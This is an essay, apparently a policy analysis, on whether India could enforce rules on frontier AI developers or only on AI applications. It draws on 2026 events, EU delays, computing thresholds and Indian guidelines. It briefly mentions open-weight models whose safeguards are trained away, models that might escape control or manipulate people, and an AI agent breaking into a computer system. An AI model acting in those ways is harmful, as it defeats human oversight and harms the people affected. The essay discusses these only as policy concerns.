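Their claim about open models is stronger now than when they made it. QLoRA, a fine-tuning method, had already cut the memory needed to adapt a 65-billion-parameter model from more than 780 gigabytes to 48, which fits on a single GPU. A company in Bengaluru could take a powerful open-weight model, train away its safeguards and publish the result. Abungu and colleagues proposed that such companies assess the risks, report them to the government and get approval before releasing the most dangerous versions. They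 admitted that this would take well-resourced agencies, and pointed to India's monitoring of tax compliance as evidence that it can run them when it cares enough. India could plausibly enforce this rule on models because the company is in India, though somebody in another country could still remove the safeguards and publish the result.

The claim about diplomacy has turned out to be true, though in a way that is awkward for those worried about frontier risks. Abungu and colleagues recalled that India had pressed for rich countries to carry heavier duties under the 2015 Paris climate agreement, and that developing countries had won more freedom to override drug patents in 2001. India has since influenced AI diplomacy too. The global AI summits began in 2023 with a focus on the existential risks of frontier AI. The summit India hosted in February 2026 focused on AI's real-world impact, according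 to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), the parent organisation of Carnegie India. That July, an Indian minister told a UN meeting in Geneva that India wanted AI to be safe and secure, as IANS's *India remains committed to shape safe AI future* (2026) reported.

So India can change the international agenda, but it helped move attention away from frontier risks when it hosted the summit. Many analysts would defend that choice. The analysts in CNA's *Global calls to slow AI advancement are growing* (2026) saw wider adoption of AI, and its consequences, as the more immediate concern for India. Abungu and colleagues had warned that countries that saw advanced AI as essential to their development might support weaker international rules.

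Founding Fuel's *India's AI Gambit* proposes that India use its influence to rally developing countries behind a global limit of 10^28 operations for training a model, a thousand times the EU's threshold. Enforcing this would require audits of American and Chinese data centres, and the limit would still allow a dangerous model that needed less computing power.

### The size of the Indian market

Other writers put more weight on India's customers. Yadav (2026) writes in *The fable lesson* that India is the largest market for AI users and developers after the US and China. Dataquest's *India can export AI trust as a service* quotes an advocate who credits Italy's 2023 ban on ChatGPT with privacy controls that OpenAI then offered worldwide. India's larger market should let it do more than Italy did, but Italy was asking for a fairly easy change and had EU data protection law behind it. Delaying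 a new model or opening its training records to inspectors would be a far greater burden on a developer.

The US government can also weaken India's position. In June 2026 it told Anthropic to block foreign users from Fable, its newest model, Yadav reports. India's threat to shut a company out is less effective if the company's own government may cut off access anyway. Losing access would also hurt Indians, since 41 percent of Indian workers use AI almost every day, compared with 19 percent of Americans. A joint demand from several countries would be harder to refuse. Dataquest's *Sovereignty vs Safety* urged India and other middle powers to press developers together for evaluations and enforceable commitments.

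The Strategic Foresight Group, an Indian think tank, made the national security case in a paper published shortly before the February summit. It found that India had no dedicated institution to assess extreme risks from AI, according to StratNews Global's *Paper Flags AI’s Emerging National Security Risks*. It wanted the National Security Council to work through scenarios with engineers who understand advanced models, and recommended standard procedures for cases in which somebody might use AI to develop weapons. India has the means to do both, and they would help it prepare for an announcement like the one of 5 December. The group also suggested strict entry barriers for models that might escape control or manipulate people on a large scale. These barriers would amount to licensing and have the same problem with open-weight models. Hindustan Times' *The door is open* (2026) was more optimistic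 about legislation and argued that India could use it immediately to shape AI safety.

### Influencing models without licensing them

A government can affect how developers test and monitor their models without deciding which models they may release, for example by testing models in partnership with them. Kapoor and Zutshi report that the US Department of Commerce has agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to examine models before public release. India would need an AI safety institute to do this, as Mohanty has argued since 2024. Hindustan Times' *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* (2026) warned that without one, others would define AI safety for the developing world. An Indian institute could offer developers tests in Indian languages or on copies of Indian payment systems in return. It would still depend on the developers' goodwill and on American export controls,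 which Chourasia says helped restrict several new models to a small trusted group.

A government could make incident reporting compulsory, and the consultation paper on AI regulation that India's government was preparing in October could propose this. Most developers would probably comply, because reporting takes little effort and a concealed breach can be very embarrassing, but officials would have trouble finding unreported incidents. A reporting duty on developers is also itself a light rule on models, so anyone who offers it as a reply to the objection has already accepted part of the objection.

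Mohanty's suggestion of attaching conditions to government contracts could apply to frontier developers too. Ministries and state-owned banks could buy AI only from developers that share their safety tests, report incidents promptly and accept audits. If a developer broke these terms, the government could stop paying, which is much easier than collecting a fine from a company in California. A test for dangerous abilities covers the whole model, so its results would also be relevant to the developer's other customers. The terms would have no effect on developers that give their models away.

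These measures come closest to answering the objection because they change what developers do before and after an accident. With a reporting duty or a contract of this kind, Australia might have heard about the Medicare breach a month earlier. None of the measures would let India stop a foreign release it considered too dangerous. It would still have to rely on the developer or the developer's home government to do that.

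## Whether rules on applications are easier to enforce

In early June 2026 the Reserve Bank of India gave banks and other firms it supervises until the end of the month to report the gaps in their defences against frontier-AI cyber risks. Each firm's board had to approve the report (Nadkarni, 2026, *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*). An Indian authority would struggle to get a board-approved report from a company in San Francisco.

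Application rules are easiest to enforce when a regulator already inspects the companies they cover. The Reserve Bank, for example, licenses and inspects banks, so it can add questions about AI to those inspections.

Existing laws and officials' knowledge of a sector also help them enforce rules on applications. India forbids clinics to reveal the sex of a foetus, because some families abort female foetuses. *India AI Governance Guidelines* (Ravindran, Singh, Ghosh et al., 2025), written by a government committee, warns that people could misuse AI models that read scans to get round this ban. An official who already inspects ultrasound clinics is more likely to know what to look for than a specialist in testing language models.

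### Many deployers and few developers

Rules on models would take fewer officials to enforce than rules on applications. If the Reserve Bank examined one lending model at each of 1,000 lenders, and each examination took one official two weeks, the work would occupy about 40 officials for a year. That would cover one use of AI in one sector. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, and a single team could follow all of them.

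The difference in workload is smaller than these numbers suggest. An inspector can check a sample of lenders and rely on penalties to deter the rest. Many lenders also buy the same scoring product, so one good test of it could cover them all. A regulator of frontier models must check every main developer, and it needs staff who could earn far more working for those developers.

Licensed lenders are also easier to supervise than firms without a sectoral regulator. No inspector visits a recruitment agency that uses a model to reject job applicants, and the government may not know that the agency uses AI. Enforcement then depends on complaints from applicants, who may not know either. India's consumer protection authority, however, has acted against firms that no sectoral regulator supervises. In June 2026 it fined the tutoring company PhysicsWallah and the Indian arm of the software firm McAfee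 for deceptive website designs, but Nadkarni calls the fines "very nominal".

| | Banks and other licensed firms | Firms without a sectoral regulator | Foreign frontier developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | Thousands | Far more | A handful |
| How the state finds them | Licence registers | Complaints and news reports | Public releases, or the developers' own disclosures |
| Who could inspect them | Existing inspectors, after training | Usually nobody at present | Specialists India would have to hire |
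| Main sanction | Limits on business or loss of the licence | Fines and compensation | Fines on Indian income, or loss of market access |

### Bangladesh, Ghana, Rwanda and Indonesia

Evidence from other developing countries gives little support to the idea that application rules are easy to enforce. *Developing countries are writing AI laws they cannot enforce* (Chowdhury and Das, 2026) compares four countries' AI plans with the institutions that exist to carry them out. Chowdhury and Das are former Bangladeshi civil servants who now study AI at the University of Melbourne.

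| Country | Document | Planned institution | Position in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh | National AI policy, early 2026 | Seven regulatory bodies and an oversight committee | Still a proposal |
| Ghana | National AI strategy, 2023 | Responsible AI Office | Does not exist |
| Rwanda | National AI policy, 2023 | Responsible AI Office | Not yet open |
| Indonesia | National AI strategy, 2020 | AI Ethics Council | Does not exist |

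Despite the article's title, these are policies and strategies rather than laws, and Chowdhury and Das do not describe any of them as regulating frontier models. Bangladesh's policy comes closest to regulation because it makes impact assessments mandatory for high-risk AI systems, which is a rule on applications. The country's planned data authority would probably begin with about a dozen officials on loan from another part of government, most with no background in machine learning. They would have trouble judging a bank's impact assessment, and even more trouble judging a frontier model.

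Money is also short. Rwanda's policy would cost an estimated $76.5 million over five years, and by 2023 the country had raised $1.2 million, less than 2 percent of that. Chowdhury and Das also cite the AGILE Index of 40 countries, in which middle-income countries score more than 40 percentage points below rich ones on how well governments can put AI regulation into practice. The index figure doesn't separate rules on models from rules on applications, so it doesn't show which are easier to enforce.

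They advise the state to concentrate on two or three sectors, train civil servants before it deploys AI, make government databases work together, and fund one regulator with real authority. The focus on a few sectors is close to Mohanty's approach, but Mohanty would leave enforcement to each sector's own regulator. A country as poor as Rwanda may not have the money to train several regulators.

### Delays in the EU

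The EU has had trouble with application rules too, despite having far more money. The AI Act gave member states until August 2025 to name the bodies that would enforce it, but Chowdhury and Das report that only eight of the 27 had formally done so. The technical standards that companies need to prove compliance were also late.

In July 2026 an amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems, as The National Law Review reported that month. The rules for the listed uses, such as credit scoring, moved from August 2026 to December 2027. Those for AI inside products that have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, moved to August 2028.

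The duties on general-purpose models stayed on schedule. They needed one office in Brussels, which has about 140 staff for all its work, while the rules on applications needed authorities in 27 countries and standards for uses ranging from exam software to border control.

This is good evidence that model rules can be easier to set up. It is weaker evidence on whether developers obey them, since the Commission has been able to impose fines for only four months. India would also find such an arrangement harder to set up than the EU did, because its market is worth less to developers. Vietnam may eventually offer a closer comparison, as it now has a comprehensive AI law in force, with different duties at each stage of an AI system's life (Khaitan & Co, *Global AI Brief*, 2026).

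### The weakness of computing thresholds

A regulator of frontier models has to decide which models its rules cover. Lawmakers have mostly based this on the amount of computing used in training, with a threshold of 10^25 operations in the EU and 10^26 in California's SB 53. But Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, has said that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026).

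Some of those models advanced the frontier. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish attributed many recent gains to better algorithms and warned that a threshold of 10^26 FLOPs alone could miss capable models, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. Since June, Anthropic has proposed 10^25 instead. Founding Fuel wanted India to promote a global limit of 10^28, which is more than a hundred times the compute used to train most of that year's Claude models, so it would not have affected them.

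As algorithms improve, more companies can train a capable model below any fixed computing threshold. A threshold low enough to catch them all would lose the advantage of applying to only a handful of developers. AI companies also usually keep their computing figures secret from competitors, so an Indian official would often have to take a developer's word for how much it used.

Other technical measures have the same problem. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that developers set common limits using pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this measure does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems. A regulator would also need the developer's internal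 data to use pretraining loss.

India could instead use developers' Indian revenue or number of Indian users to decide which ones to regulate, and it has some means of checking both. That would cover the companies it has the most power over, but it would miss a developer with no Indian customers whose agent broke into an Indian computer system.

### India's withdrawn advisory and the 2025 guidelines

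In March 2024, India's MeitY told companies to get government permission before deploying certain AI models in the country, with immediate effect. It withdrew the advisory after sharp criticism, as Mohanty and Sahu describe in their Carnegie Endowment paper. The episode is weak evidence that India cannot enforce rules on models, because MeitY dropped the advisory before it had really tried to enforce it.

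The following year MeitY appointed a drafting committee chaired by Balaraman Ravindran, with Mohanty as a member. It reviewed public feedback on an earlier draft, which had drawn more than 2,500 submissions. The committee's November 2025 guidelines describe India's general approach as governing AI's applications through sectoral regulators, and not regulating "the underlying technology itself". This government policy is almost identical to the rule of thumb.

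The committee did not base its position on enforcement, though. It cited limited regulatory capacity as a reason for ministries and regulators to work together, not as a reason to leave models unregulated. It also wrote that officials and regulators often lack the technical knowledge to evaluate AI purchases or oversee how AI is deployed. Regulators need that knowledge to enforce rules on applications.

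Much of the plan was therefore voluntary. Organisations would report AI incidents to a national database without the threat of penalties, and regulators would avoid licensing unless they considered it necessary. The committee allowed for new laws in the long term, as risks and capabilities changed. In December 2025 the government told Parliament that a single law for all sectors was not needed at that stage, according to EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026).

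### Synthetic content and the courts

Binding rules on AI-generated content followed on 20 February 2026. They require online platforms to detect and label such content and to restrict it when it is harmful. These are application rules because the duty depends on the content, not the model that produced it. MeitY has since proposed a stricter requirement that the label stay visible throughout a video.

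The government's main leverage is "safe harbour", which protects platforms from legal liability for what their users post. Under further draft rules, a platform that ignored MeitY's advisories could lose this protection, according to AZB & Partners' *India AI Regulatory Tracker* (2026). The ministry could make that threat without inspecting any model.

Court orders are better documented than ministry enforcement of the February rules. Nadkarni's columns of April, July and August 2026 describe many court cases and several ministry notices, but no penalty under those rules. On 5 August the Bombay High Court ordered platforms to take down deepfakes of Nitin Gadkari, a government minister. Nadkarni reports that the court also asked why platforms had no effective way to deal with clearly abusive material without making victims go to court. The rules had been in effect for more than five months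 by then, so at least some platforms were still not handling such material well.

Indian courts have acted under existing law, which supports Mohanty's view that India can do a lot without an AI statute. But most of the people in these cases are well known. In April the courts moved to protect the film stars Kartik Aaryan and Allu Arjun, according to Nadkarni, and in July the Delhi High Court ordered the removal of five posts about a member of parliament. One exception is a woman in Singapore whose case led the Madras High Court to order a prompt police investigation. A shopkeeper who suspects that a bank's model treated her unfairly has less evidence to show a judge than someone who has a fake video of themselves.

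These rules also complicate the comparison between local deployers and foreign developers, because they regulate uses but place many of the duties on a few American platforms. Regulating uses does not make a company in California easier to reach. In summer 2026, MeitY gave WhatsApp three days to justify a new username feature and asked it to delay the Indian launch. On 9 July the ministry was still waiting for a reply.

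### A coordinating group without the regulators

On 13 April 2026 MeitY set up the AI Governance and Economic Group to coordinate policy across government. Ravindran's committee had suggested that such a group include the Reserve Bank, the securities regulator SEBI, and the telecoms, competition and data protection authorities. MeitY's *Constitution of AI Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG)* (2026) lists ten members, who are ministers, senior officials and advisers. None represents a sectoral regulator.

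The government's defence, according to IndiaAI's *Government of India constitutes AI Governance and Economic Group*, is that regulators keep their own roles while the group deals with problems that cross sectors. The Reserve Bank has kept working on AI since April, but one of the group's tasks is to sort uses of AI into "deploy", "pilot" and "defer". If the group put credit scoring under "deploy", the Reserve Bank would have to supervise the results of a decision it had no vote on.

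Nadkarni reports that the expert committee that advises on AI policy alongside the group includes three industry associations. It is odd to include them and leave out the sectoral regulators, since India's policy relies on those regulators to enforce the rules.

### The move towards an AI law

The government changed its position on legislation in 2026. On 11 June Ashwini Vaishnaw, the minister in charge of MeitY, said India needed a law specifically for AI because the world had changed since the Information Technology Act of 2000. In July MeitY's top civil servant said the ministry would consult interested groups and begin drafting the law.

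On 8 October Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper within a month, focused on "safety related to AI use", according to IANS's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026). He also said industry would have to take primary responsibility for dealing with the risks. On 23 October he said AI's risks now warranted a law and additional regulation, but did not explain what had changed his mind, EconoTimes reported.

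The paper had still not appeared on 6 December. MeitY cited developments in advanced AI models as the reason, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026). The delay came amid global concern about AI and encryption, the day after Anthropic and OpenAI announced weaknesses they had found in cryptography. Vaishnaw had described the paper in terms of how people use AI, and it may still propose only application rules, but the ministry evidently thinks that developments in frontier models affect what it should propose.

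### Self-regulation and the light touch

Critics of self-regulation can cite PIB's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), an official summary of the committee's work, which concedes that voluntary frameworks have no legal force, that liability is unclear, and that users often lack an effective way to complain. Chowdhury and Das argue that unenforced rules are worse than they look because they mislead citizens into thinking they are protected. They also object to letting companies help write the rules. Nigeria's 2025 AI strategy drew on a Google report that recommended using cloud services first, which would benefit Google's own cloud business. Even an honest company has little reason to publicise bias in its own lending model.

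Defenders of light-touch regulation reply that voluntary measures can change as quickly as the technology. Ravindran and colleagues expect these measures to produce evidence for better binding rules later, but accept that high-risk uses in health or finance may need more safeguards from the start. The Reserve Bank and the courts have also acted without waiting for an AI law. Binding powers have dangers too. The Editors Guild of India and other press bodies demanded that MeitY withdraw its draft rules on online content, and the Software Freedom Law Centre warned of "unprecedented amounts of digital censorship".

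The critics have the stronger case on lending and hiring, where the people a model harms often do not know it was involved and so cannot pressure the company. The defenders' case is better on speech, because a ministry that can take away a platform's legal protection may get lawful posts removed just by threatening to use that power.

### How far India's record can test the premise

India has never enforced a rule on frontier models, so its record cannot show that application rules are easier to enforce. It does show that one powerful regulator can get answers quickly from firms it licenses. But the Reserve Bank's June deadline produced reports about cyber risk, not fairer loans, and its guidance on models was only days old in early December. Judging the guidance would require knowing how many banks found problems in their models and how many refused applicants won a review.

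The Reserve Bank is also not typical of regulators in poorer countries, or even in India. A country where a dozen borrowed officials have to oversee every use of AI might get more from a short list of duties on large developers, especially if it asked for documents that the EU already requires. The developers would have to be willing to share them.

India could test fairly cheaply whether rules on model developers are harder to enforce. It could require frontier developers with Indian customers to report serious incidents within a few days, then compare those reports with what the same companies disclosed in Europe and the United States. Officials could identify developers that were ignoring the rule by looking for incidents disclosed there but not in India.
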